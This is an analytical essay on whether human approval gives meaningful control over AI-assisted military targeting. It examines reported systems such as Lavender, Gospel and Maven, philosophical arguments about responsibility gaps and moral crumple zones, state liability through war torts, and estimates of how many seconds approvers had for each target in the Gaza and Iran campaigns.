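*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) discusses press reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that nominated people in Gaza as targets. One anonymous source said that they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure that it was a man. If that is accurate, the person approving the recommendation checked only the target's sex. This check would have spared a woman whom the software had listed by mistake, but not a man.

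Tracing might still be satisfied if a senior officer designed the procedure, knew how often the software was wrong and accepted that others would hold him to account. Somebody would then be to blame, although no step in the process would have saved the man. Conversely, if analysts have already checked recent evidence for a target and the approver only confirms that nothing has changed since, an approval of a few seconds may be the last step in a process that tracks the relevant reasons very well. Whether the approver also satisfies tracing depends on whether he or she understands how those earlier checks work and where they fail.

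Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a person can keep control even when many levels of command and software separate them from the effect. A distant commander with a well-designed system could therefore meet both of their conditions for control without looking at any individual target, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants a person to judge each attack.

Amoroso and colleagues set a stricter test for decision support. The people deciding must be able to assess whether the software's inferences are true, form a considered judgment about its recommendation, foresee the likely effects of acting on it, and reject it. Their main reason is that a person is needed as a fail-safe to catch errors the designers did not foresee, because an average error rate does not show which outputs are wrong. That is a good reason to want a person there if people do catch such errors, but experiments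 on automation bias cast some doubt on whether they do.

### A platoon leader's mistake

Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, bases his argument for human judgment on his own mistake. Ramos (2026) recounts in *We Shot the Wrong People* that in August 2009 his platoon was 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight in the mountains. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were hurt, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

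Ramos wants software to inform such decisions. That day, it might have combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions. But he does not want it to make the decision, because ground combat is full of deception and ambiguity. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. A soldier tries to infer intent from the surroundings, whereas software, in Ramos's view, compares pixels with patterns it has learned.

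The story is weak evidence that people judge well. Ramos was close to the decision in rank, time and number of targets, had far more information than the general with the list, and still got it wrong. By his account every source agreed, so it isn't clear what contradiction the software would have found. Agreement between sources is also weaker evidence than it seems if they influence one another. Suppose the intercepts, the snipers and the gunners were each wrong one time in ten. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong together only one time in a thousand. If the intercepts had led the snipers and the gunners to expect an enemy there, all three would be wrong together much more often. For the same reason, an analyst's agreement with the software is weaker evidence if the analyst starts from its conclusion and looks for confirmation.

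The account is better evidence about accountability. Ramos could explain what he knew, who told him and why he believed them. The general who approved building 137 could not give such an explanation, having never formed a belief about that building.

### Whether 200 buildings are one attack

If bombing 200 buildings is a single attack, a rule that a person must judge each attack might require only one judgment. The protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", and states disagree about where one attack ends and the next begins. For autonomous weapons, the ICRC counts each time the weapon selects and strikes a specific person or object as an attack, and considers the attack to start when a person activates the weapon.

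Ten states, including Britain, France and Germany, have said that the military advantage of an attack should be assessed for the attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this within limits. A force that strikes several radars to disable one air-defence network may count what each strike contributes to that aim. But the attack as a whole must be a finite event, and strikes that are not connected in this way need separate assessments.

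Defenders of long target lists gain little by calling a list one attack. Grouping the strikes changes how a commander weighs advantage against harm, but the duty to verify still applies to each objective. Whether Building 137 is a clinic doesn't depend on how many other buildings the force bombs that night. The protocol also prohibits bombardment that treats clearly separate military targets in a town as a single target.

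The ICRC's side must also concede that the person who judges each target need not be the general. The phrase "those who plan or decide" is plural, and the ICRC itself assigns the duty to commanders and to others who plan and carry out attacks. An analyst can verify a building, and the general can rely on that work without reviewing the file. This works only if the analyst's doubts reach somebody with the power to act on them. In the case of building 137, the date of the record did not reach such a person.

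### Whether the law requires a human or only a result

Whether a force has complied with Article 57 depends more on how thoroughly it checked the target than on whether it hit the right building. But the article does not specify that a person must do the checking. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), the researcher Anna Greipl observes that the law of war rarely mentions a human decision-maker explicitly, although experts widely assume that there is one. Software might also make fewer mistakes than people. If it misidentified one building in 200 and tired analysts misidentified four, insisting on the analysts would mean three more misidentified buildings.

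The ICRC replies that the law binds people, not machines. Software may carry out technical tasks, but a person must judge whether those tasks are sufficient for the attack at hand, and remains accountable for that judgment. Under this view, a force can still use the more accurate software, and one that has it but leaves it switched off may not be doing everything feasible. But the person cannot rely on a general certificate that the system works without asking whether it works for records as old as these.

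Another reply is that proportionality judgments have no measurable result to check them against. The Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments in military targeting* (2023) summarises the work of Taylor Woodcock, who concluded that such systems lacked the capacity for the contextual and value judgments that proportionality requires. AI has improved enormously since 2023, so that conclusion may not last, but the difficulty of testing this capacity probably will last longer. Engineers can compare a system's identifications with what was in the buildings, but there is no agreed list of how many deaths were excessive in past attacks.

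*On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) responds to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who had criticised opponents of autonomous weapons for talking as if the weapons made decisions. Its reply does not depend on people being good at judging attacks. It argues that the law was written with human abilities and limitations in mind, so that flawed law and flawed humans fit together. The duty to call off an attack when it "becomes apparent" that the target is civilian is perhaps an example, since it presupposes someone who can notice this.

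Greipl is sympathetic to human judgment but thinks lawyers have idealised it by imagining a rational person in control of a neutral tool. In practice, the tool also affects what the person notices. Software designed to detect threatening movement may flag a civilian whose disability makes them walk unusually. A reviewer with the same assumption about how civilians walk will probably accept the flag, and the review then provides no independent check.

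Amoroso and colleagues argue from results in the other direction. Reports put Lavender's error rate at about 10 per cent, and from this Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the army accepted a virtual certainty of attacking unlawful targets and so broke the law. As a general rule, this would be too strict. Even at an error rate of 1 per cent, the general's list would very probably contain a mistake, and few long bombing campaigns could have met such a standard. It seems better to ask whether feasible checks would have lowered the error rate, as they quite likely would have where a review took 20 seconds.

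The case for having a person check that each target is correctly identified is largely practical, and would weaken if software became reliably better at identifying targets than the people who check its work. The case for having a person judge proportionality is stronger, because better software would not settle how much civilian harm is excessive.

### When there are only seconds

Air defence seems to be the clearest counterexample. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from an American advocacy group, notes that the Phalanx gun, the Navy's Aegis system and the Patriot in its automatic mode have for decades been able to fire without a person pulling the trigger for each shot. Missiles arrive so fast that a sailor who had to study each one would probably be killed before finishing.

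The ICRC does not ask for that. Such systems mostly fire at missiles and other projectiles, which are military by nature, and almost always under a human supervisor who can cancel an attack. Forces generally use them where there are no civilians, or take steps to keep civilians out. Under those conditions, a person can judge in advance that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful. Ramos also accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace. But the sky can contain civilians too, such as those on the airliner that the Vincennes shot down, so the exception fits incoming missiles better than aircraft.

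This reply makes the rule workable but also changes it, because the person now judges a set of possible attacks beforehand, kept small enough to judge, rather than each attack as it happens. Deveraux (2026) similarly urges the Pentagon to define human judgment across the whole engagement instead of focusing on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. The remaining disagreement is about how tight the limits on that set must be. The ICRC wants the user to be able to foresee that any strike, anywhere in the area and at any time during the operation, will comply with the law. A ship's defence against missiles can meet that standard. An order to attack every vehicle that resembles a troop carrier, on roads that civilians also use, fails it because the user cannot foresee that every strike will be lawful.

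It is also a weak argument for approving buildings quickly. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish time that is scarce by nature, as when a missile is on its way, from time that commanders make scarce by expecting people to keep pace with the software. Buildings usually stay where they are, but some military targets move, and a delay can lead to soldiers' deaths, which is why "feasible" takes military considerations into account. But nobody has shown that spending two more hours checking the barracks on the general's list would have done any harm.

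Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, suggest a more limited requirement for the Danish forces: commanders should get enough information about a system's training, testing and risks to meet their legal standard. This would help the general decide which buildings need another look, but someone would still have to check them. The ICRC argues that a weapon's speed does not excuse an attacker from taking a precaution that a slower method would have allowed. If the same reasoning applies to decision support, a force that can nominate 200 buildings a day but check only 50 should send the general a list of 50.

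## The view that blame misses the people who had control

Defenders of distant command and defenders of human judgment disagree about what the general had to know about building 137, but both expect to find a person who can fairly answer for bombing it. Some philosophers and lawyers doubt this. They think the person who takes the blame may not be among the people who controlled the outcome, even if a responsible officer is named in advance.

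### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in *The responsibility gap* (2004). His argument begins with control. He argues that people are responsible for an action only if they knew the facts around it, could decide freely, and had suitable alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the maker to the user by stating what the machine will do. For example, someone who burns down the house with a candle is at fault, but the maker is at fault if the candle explodes.

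Matthias argues that machines that learn upset this arrangement. Suppose a Mars rover learns from experience which ground is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator gave no command to go there. The programmer wrote a sound algorithm, and the error came from data the rover gathered after landing. Neither could have predicted the accident, so neither had control over it, and blaming either would be unjust. Matthias adds that society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work, so there will be some harms for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

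In a footnote, Matthias also denies that statistics settle who is responsible for an error. Even if 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance, this does not guarantee that a given lift will make no error. This challenges the defenders of distant command, who rely heavily on tested error rates. But requiring a guarantee seems too strict. A surgeon who knows that one patient in a hundred dies from an operation can be responsible for taking that risk without knowing which patient it will be. The general's decision is still the general's, though it is harder to justify because the people in the clinic, unlike the surgeon's patients, did not agree to the risk.

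The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about war. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and asks whom a court should try. The argument runs as follows:

1. Fighting justly requires that somebody can fairly be responsible for the deaths. This is the least respect an army owes its enemies, and grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why.
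2. The programmers are not to blame if they disclosed the weapon's limitations, or if it makes choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not to blame if the weapon really chooses its own targets, because the commander does not control the choice.
4. The machine is not to blame, because blame makes sense only where punishment does, and punishment requires something that can suffer.
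5. It is therefore unethical to use such weapons.

Sparrow compares the weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their officers do not control them but too immature to bear the blame. An army could still hold commanders responsible for whatever the weapons do, but it would then risk punishing them for something they could not control.

Sparrow's argument depends mostly on the premise about the commander. Sparrow accepts that using a merely unpredictable weapon is like firing artillery, where the officer who gives the order is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. The argument therefore applies only to weapons that decide in some fuller sense, and Sparrow did not claim in 2007 that any existed. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, published later in the same journal as Sparrow's article, the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, rejects the argument as resting on an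 incoherent picture. One way to make that objection is to say that a weapon is either an agent, which could itself be blamed, or equipment, for which its users are responsible. Sparrow cites child soldiers as a reason to think that something can fall between the two.

Sparrow remains cautious about identifying such weapons in the real world. When asked in Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026) about the Russian drone that killed three civilians near a Ukrainian petrol station, he was not sure that it counted as fully autonomous, because people had chosen the kind of object to attack, picked the petrol station and launched the drone. If it was not fully autonomous, his argument does not imply a responsibility gap in this case.

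### Whether the gap extends to software that only recommends

In 2007 Sparrow thought that requiring a person to approve each use of lethal force would avoid the problem for a while. But he added that a version of it returns when the person depends on an AI for the facts. His example is a fighter pilot who has seconds to act on a display that labels other aircraft as friend or foe. Sparrow leaves open whether the pilot is responsible if the label is wrong.

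Matthias has less faith in human checkers. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas that have no specialist. An expert could solve the problem by confirming each diagnosis, but the program is needed only where experts are unavailable. He also considers supervision impossible when a machine has better information than its supervisor or works too fast to follow. An army that buys targeting software because it has too few analysts would have much the same difficulty checking the output.

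However, a general who distrusts line 137 can leave the building alone, while a pilot who distrusts the label on an enemy aircraft may be shot down. Matthias's own conditions for responsibility include having alternatives, and the general had one. Because he could have waited, his ignorance is a poor excuse, though it would be a decent one for someone who had to act at once. The crucial fact was also within human reach, since an analyst had read the date of the record.

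A harder case is one where the software flags a man because his calls and movements, across thousands of records, resemble those of known fighters, and no analyst can reconstruct the resemblance. The analyst can still look for other evidence, and the approver can refuse if there is none. Anyone who approves the strike anyway has chosen to kill on evidence that nobody can examine, which seems more like a reason for blame than an excuse. The approver has a better excuse if refusal was not a real option, for instance because superiors expected a certain number of approvals each day. But then the superiors are to blame for setting that expectation.

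Zampaglione, Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, describe how interactions between the parts of a battlefield management system can produce behaviour that nobody programmed, which may result in unreliable intelligence or inaccurate targeting. This makes the unpredictability Matthias described more plausible for decision support than it was in 2004, but the approver can still refuse.

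### When the nearest person takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) focuses more on who gets blamed than on who deserves it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a nearby operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they misjudged the level and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had kept the reactor running even though a filter had been clogging for weeks. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline attributing it mainly to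 human error.

The loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 is a closer parallel to AI-assisted targeting. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft more than flying them. They mishandled a recoverable stall, and the plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Once it had done so, anything that went wrong counted as the pilots' failure. A rule that targeting software "only recommends" can have the same effect, making every wrong strike a human error by definition because a human approved it.

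Elish does not claim that these operators did nothing wrong, and she accepts that automation has made flying much safer. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced it to the manufacturer. Operators may therefore be less likely to take the blame if investigators have time to work before anyone names a culprit.

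In the case of building 137, the analyst is the most likely crumple zone. The analyst opened the folder, saw a six-year-old date and let the building through, along with most of 39 others. An inquiry into who last saw the date will end with the analyst. Investigators would reach someone more senior only if they asked who decided that five people were enough to check 200 folders.

### When the blame goes too high

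The opposite worry is that responsibility falls on someone too remote to be blamed for anything in particular. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, a reply to Sparrow, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) propose deliberately giving responsibility to such a person. A president or senior general would agree, as a condition of holding office, to take the blame for whatever autonomous weapons do, even if nothing else connected the official to a particular attack. Champagne and Tonkens call this "blank check" responsibility, and think that informed consent makes it fair, unlike scapegoating. An official who faced punishment would presumably insist on thorough testing. Under their proposal, the weapons should not be used if nobody is willing to sign.

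This arrangement could be a good deterrent if the punishment were certain, but it is less convincing as an account of blame. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan has to repay it if the friend does not, even though the guarantor did not spend the money. Similarly, the official would owe a penalty without having done the particular wrong. Sparrow's grieving relatives would learn who had signed the agreement but still not know why anyone bombed the clinic. It is also unclear who would punish a president. Without a penalty, a president could say "I take full responsibility" with little consequence.

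Blame can move both up and down the chain of command after the same strike. A minister might accept responsibility in a speech and an analyst might lose a career, while nobody asks about the colonel who decided how many analysts to assign. Accidents in power stations and airliners cannot show how often armies behave this way.

### Many hands

Matthias worried that nobody had enough control, but in a headquarters the more common problem is that many people each had some. Elish takes the phrase "the problem of many hands" from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who used it for the programmers, managers and executives behind the Therac-25. Engineers, analysts, lawyers and commanders all contribute to an AI-assisted strike. Each can say that their own part was small and that somebody else should have caught the mistake. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025)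 adds that military AI distributes agency between people and machines, which lets each person blame the machine as well.

Each person's share of control can be larger than it looks. Suppose the software wrongly nominates 16 buildings, and the analysts, the lawyer and the general each catch half of the mistakes that reach them. Eight get past the analysts, four past the lawyer and two past the general. If any one stage had caught three-quarters instead, only one would have remained, so each stage could have halved the number of wrong strikes even if the others did no better. This optimistically assumes that nobody checks less carefully because someone else is also checking.

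According to Elish, Nissenbaum's point was that many hands obscure the responsibility of key individuals but do not remove it. This fits the most common reply to all these arguments, that somebody always chose to field the system, set its thresholds and staff its checks. Under the error rates assumed earlier, the officer who allowed the oldest records into the system added 1.4 expected mistakes to the list. That officer made the decision before the general saw any of the list, and probably had plenty of time to think. Schulzke similarly argues, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, that the military chain of command offers a way to assign responsibility for what autonomous weapons do.

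The reply rebuts the claim that nobody had control, but it changes what the person is responsible for. The officer who allowed the old records to be used exposed unknown people to a risk, like a factory manager who removes the guard from a machine. If the risk was unjustified, that was a serious wrong, even though the officer never decided anything about the clinic. The decision to use the records may satisfy the tracing condition for meaningful human control. Relatives who ask why the clinic was bombed will get a true answer, but it will be about the army's policy on old records.

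Sometimes there may be no wrongdoing to find. Perhaps the army had only five analysts, everyone worked carefully, the estimated error rate was reasonable, and the strikes still destroyed a clinic. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that a responsibility gap is not necessarily a problem. That may be right about blame, but the people in the clinic have still suffered a loss, and somebody could compensate them for it.

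### Making the state pay

In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof thinks that the state should be held responsible. A war crime requires someone to act wilfully, which courts usually take to mean intentionally or recklessly. An autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship that it had classified as a warship, and no one would be guilty of a war crime if no one had acted wilfully, even though the result would look like one. Crootof considers a ban on such weapons unlikely to succeed and possibly harmful, since they may turn out to be more humane than soldiers.

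Crootof's solution comes from tort law, the part of domestic law under which people sue for injuries. It grew during the Industrial Revolution, when machines began to injure many strangers by accident. Unlike criminal law, which prohibits conduct, tort law can permit a useful but dangerous activity and make whoever carries it out pay for the damage. A "war tort" would be a serious violation of the law of war for which the state is responsible. Crootof argues for strict liability, under which a victim does not have to prove that anyone was at fault.

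In a second article with the same main title, Crootof (2022) extended the idea beyond autonomous weapons and to lawful attacks. This matters because much of the harm to civilians in war is legal. If the army took every feasible precaution and still mistook the clinic for a barracks, it may have broken no rule, and then nobody owes the victims anything. If it skipped a check it could easily have made, the state is liable for a wrongful act. But Lawfare's *The Case for War Torts* explains that even then, the law of state responsibility gives individual victims no right to compensation. Hathaway and Squires (2026), in *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians*, note that civilians often receive nothing even when a state acted unlawfully.

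Crootof also expects payment to give states a reason to be more careful. Suppose that each wrongly bombed building costs the state $2 million, and that the state can expect to pay $2.8 million for mistakes among the 20 buildings with the oldest records. Rechecking those buildings takes analysts ten hours and might cost $1,000. If the recheck caught only half of the mistakes, it would still save $1.4 million, which could persuade a finance ministry that saw the figures.

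But the general would not pay any of this. Champagne and Tonkens observe that fining a company works only because the fine hurts people with a stake in the company. A penalty on a state falls mostly on taxpayers, hardly any of whom had a say in how many analysts checked the folders. It would change the general's behaviour only if the defence ministry let it affect budgets or promotions. A rich state might also pay and carry on as before.

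Critics can object that collective liability lets individuals escape responsibility. Crootof replies that war torts and war crimes would overlap, as torts and crimes do in domestic law. A drunk driver, for example, can go to prison while the insurer pays the victim. This reply is sound in principle, but under strict liability victims don't have to prove fault, so they have less reason to find out who decided what, and a government may prefer paying to explaining. Compensation would do more for accountability if it came with an inquiry whose findings the victim's family could read.

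### Schwarz's objection to the question

Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London, who wrote *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* with Neil Renic, thinks that much of this debate has lost sight of ethics. In a September 2026 essay, *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, she argues that the long literature on the responsibility gap has not resolved it in any way that takes moral responsibility seriously. Attention has gone instead to designing and certifying systems that comply with the law of war. But an act can be lawful without being ethical, and a vague phrase like "responsible AI" can hide the difference.

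Schwarz traces "responsibility" to its Latin root, which implies a pledge to answer to somebody. On this account, responsibility is a relation between people, and it has to include the people subjected to force as humans, not data points. She would therefore ask whether present actions are likely to lead to a more violent future, rather than what makes instruments of violence legally compliant. Her *On the new demise of ethics* (2025) argues that ethical reflection has disappeared as AI becomes basic military infrastructure and allows armed forces to inflict violence on a large scale at machine speed.

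Her question concerns a problem that a legal review can miss. Every strike may pass its review even if faster software leads the force to hit more wrong buildings in total. A lawyer who examines one target at a time has no reason to notice the increase. Filler agrees with Schwarz that compliance is not the same as ethics, and separately warns against confusing traceability with accountability. Even with a complete log of who clicked what, a strike could still have been wrong.

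The legal question is still worth asking, since the duty to verify targets would have sent an analyst back to the 20 oldest records. Schwarz's question is also much harder to answer. Nobody can say with confidence whether a given program will make the next decade more violent, and the general with the list is in no position to try. The people who could try are the ministers, legislators and senior officers who decide whether to buy the software and how many strikes to plan around it. Filler's view that every option in war leaves some moral residue applies to them too, because without the software an army's strikes might be slower and less accurate. They would have to compare the harm they expect without the software to the harm they expect with it, including harm from any extra strikes.

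## What reported targeting systems leave for people to decide

Comparing the harm with and without the software requires knowing something about what the software does, and armies publish little about it. Most public accounts come from officials and companies promoting the systems or from soldiers who will speak only anonymously. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) reviewed the public record on American, Ukrainian and Israeli systems and warned that they could not independently verify the accounts or say at exactly which step a system had been used.

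### Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because it had far more drone video than its staff could watch. By 2019 it had over four million hours. The first version used computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, to pick out people and vehicles. Google worked on it until its employees protested in 2018. Commanders now use the Maven Smart System, made by the American data-analysis company Palantir. It takes in satellite and drone images, radar and infrared readings and intercepted communications, and shows the result on one map. According to Nadibaidze and colleagues, yellow boxes on the map mark potential targets and blue boxes mark places that forces should not strike.

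Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in March 2026 that besides finding targets, Maven now identifies the unit best placed to strike and suggests the direction of attack and the munitions, according to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. A commander can go from target to attack by clicking on a screen, where officers used to consult eight or nine separate systems. This is more convenient, but a commander who looks at one merged picture may never see a disagreement between two systems that could have been a warning.

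Stanley is a good source on what the program is for but a weaker one on how well it works, because he was speaking at Palantir's own conference.

The best-documented use of Maven before 2026 was on the night of 2 February 2024, when American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said Maven had helped find the targets and people had double-checked its suggestions. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) named Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, as the first civilian killed in strikes that the United States had acknowledged as AI-assisted. In late 2024 the military accepted that two civilian deaths from the strike were "more likely than not", according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*.

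Yet Central Command later said it "did not know" what part AI had played in these strikes. Filler hoped that software logs would help to hold commanders to account, but logs can't do that if the command can't say afterwards which targets the software had proposed.

### A language model in the targeting cycle

In late 2024 the Pentagon's contractors added Claude, Anthropic's language model, to Maven. Klare reports that commanders can ask the combined system for a list of targets of a given kind, such as radar stations or senior officers, ranked by strategic importance. After an attack, the system can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic in a dispute over permitted uses and recruited OpenAI and others to replace it.

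If a list holds 1,000 targets and the staff have time to examine 50 properly, the software's ranking largely determines which 50 they examine. The ranking depends on what "strategic importance" means, which is for the commander to decide at the start of the targeting cycle. Commanders make that decision when they write down clear priorities beforehand, but if they simply accept the order on the screen, they adopt whatever definition the software uses.

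The automatic damage review takes over part of the analysts' work at the end of the targeting cycle. Software that turns damage reports directly into target nominations could repeat a mistake quickly, for instance by listing a wrongly identified building again because it is still standing.

The United States used this system in the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. By the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. The targets included more than 2,000 command posts, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones, leaving some 8,000 outside those groups. The White House said all the targets were legitimate. Reporters documented wrecked civilian buildings, including a girls' school in Minab.

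Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the AI tools let leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, feared that human approval could become "a mere formality". In September 2026, witnesses similarly told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control over such decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

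### Eighty-six seconds

American forces reportedly struck roughly 1,000 targets on the first day against Iran. If one person had approved every target that day, without sleeping, they would have had about 86 seconds for each. Ten people dividing the work would have had about 14 minutes per target.

Israel's bombing of Gaza in 2023 offers a comparison. The Israeli air force struck 1,500 targets in about the first 48 hours, and the army said it had attacked 15,000 in 35 days, according to Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*. The same division gives these averages:

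| | Targets | Time for each, one approver | Time for each, ten approvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, first day | about 1,000 | 1 min 26 s | 14 min |
| Iran, first 38 days | 13,000 | 4 min 13 s | 42 min |
| Gaza, first 48 hours | 1,500 | 1 min 55 s | 19 min |
| Gaza, first 35 days | 15,000 | 3 min 22 s | 34 min |

None of these measures how long anyone took. The public accounts leave out how many people could approve targets in either campaign, whether they approved them singly or in lists, and when they did so. The timing could change the answer completely. The United States chose when to begin the war with Iran, and air-defence radars tend to stay in one place, so officers could have approved such targets in advance. One officer who worked through the first day's 1,000 targets for eight hours a day over the preceding month would also have had about 14 minutes for each. That officer would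 be further from the strikes in time but no worse informed, provided that someone rechecked the sites before the attack.

An average is also a poor guide to the difficult cases. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 targets are radars and missile launchers in open desert, and one person approves them at ten seconds each, which takes two and a half hours. The other 100 targets, in towns, can then have almost 13 minutes each within the same 24 hours. Whether this is a sensible use of the time depends on whether someone sorted the easy targets from the hard ones correctly.

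The staff who prepare targets matter as much as the person who approves them. A 2024 Georgetown University study compared the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven, with the targeting operation in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It found that about 20 people could do work that had once taken about 2,000. If 20 people working round the clock had to prepare 1,000 targets in a day, each target would get 29 minutes of human labour, compared with 48 hours if 2,000 people did the work.

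Much of the labour in the 48 hours presumably went into searching for files, copying coordinates and telephoning other offices, which software can do without loss. But some of the 2,000 people would have noticed an old date or an odd photograph while doing other work. The comparison measures output, and a force could match the output of 2,000 people while catching fewer of its own mistakes.

### Gospel and Lavender

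Israel has reportedly used at least three targeting programs in Gaza. Gospel marks buildings and other structures, Lavender marks people, and Where's Daddy tracks when a person on the target list has gone home. All three appear to draw on surveillance data that Israel has collected in Gaza over many years, though Nadibaidze and colleagues stress that little is known about which data each one uses.

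Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100, according to the intelligence officers whose account Fortune (2024) summarised. The score depended on how many characteristics a person shared with militants, and a high score made them a potential target. At one point the list reportedly held 37,000 people. The training dataset included some civil defence workers, so the software may have learned to treat the habits of rescue workers as signs of being a militant.

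Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a separate tool that used mobile phone locations to monitor whether people were leaving northern Gaza after Israel ordered them out. The tool would not nominate anyone as a target, but anyone using it to judge how empty a neighbourhood was would have to allow for families whose phones had run out of power.

The army wanted more targets well before this war. In 2019 it set up a division to produce them, and in 2022 its chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, said that it now identified as many in a month as it once had in a year. Later an Israeli colonel said that the army could assemble new targets faster than it attacked them. In principle, a surplus of targets lets a force drop every doubtful one, but RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence institute, concluded that the army had used its AI tools more for speed than for accuracy.

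Ben Daniel's explanation is political pressure. According to an account later published in the newspaper *Yedioth Ahronoth*, chief of staff Herzi Halevi told the cabinet two days into the war about the 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why there were not 5,000. Halevi answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, and Netanyahu replied, "I don't care about targets". If the account is right, the need for approval was limiting the bombing at that point. Ben Daniel argues that AI then removed the limit by supplying targets that officers could approve in seconds.

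The evidence for Gospel is fairly good, since Israeli officers have described its purpose in public. Most of the detail about Lavender comes from six unnamed intelligence officers who spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972, an Israeli-Palestinian magazine, and Fortune could not verify it. Abraham and Rachel Szor have since made a documentary, *NAZA*, named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. In *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) say they interviewed 24 soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers. This group is much larger than the first six but not entirely separate from it, because the filmmakers had already published some of the testimony in earlier articles.

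### The dispute over 20 seconds

The 20-second check of a target's sex, which Amoroso and colleagues cited, comes from one of the six officers in the +972 report. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, reproduces the passage and adds that in the early weeks the army gave general approval for using Lavender's lists, without requiring anyone to examine the raw intelligence behind a name. An officer quoted by the Guardian said they had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

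The Israeli military rejects this account. It said that such tools had "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process", and an intelligence official said that an officer must sign off on every recommendation, according to a Washington Post article reprinted by the NZ Herald. The military also denies using AI to identify terrorists and says it reviews targets carefully before a strike, according to Sumability's *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*. Jacob Nagel, a former acting national security adviser to Netanyahu, wrote in *Israel’s AI advantage is strategic, but humans in the IDF remain responsible* (2026) that the human stays "firmly in the loop" and that nobody can independently examine the film's anonymous testimony. He also wrote that he had not watched the film and did not intend to.

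Israel says that an officer signs off on each target, and the anonymous officers, who did the signing, agree. They disagree with the military about how much signing off involved, and the two sides contradict each other on whether software identified the people to be killed and whether the review was careful. A record of when each officer opened a file and when he approved it would do much to settle the dispute, but the Israeli military does not appear to have released one.

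Nagel is right that anonymous testimony is hard to check. But the soldiers asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation, and several incriminated themselves, which people seldom do for no reason. Still, the 20-second figure describes how long particular officers spent on low-ranking suspects in the first weeks, so it would be unwise to treat it as normal across the whole army and the whole war.

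The number of targets does not explain the haste, even on the officers' own account. The officer in the Guardian's report handled "dozens" of targets a day and said the 20-second check "saved a lot of time". At that rate, 60 targets take 20 minutes, and the full list of 37,000 names would take one person 206 hours. At five minutes per name, the full list would take about 3,100 hours, or four weeks' work for 20 people. An army at war might have better uses for 20 intelligence officers, but the longer check was possible.

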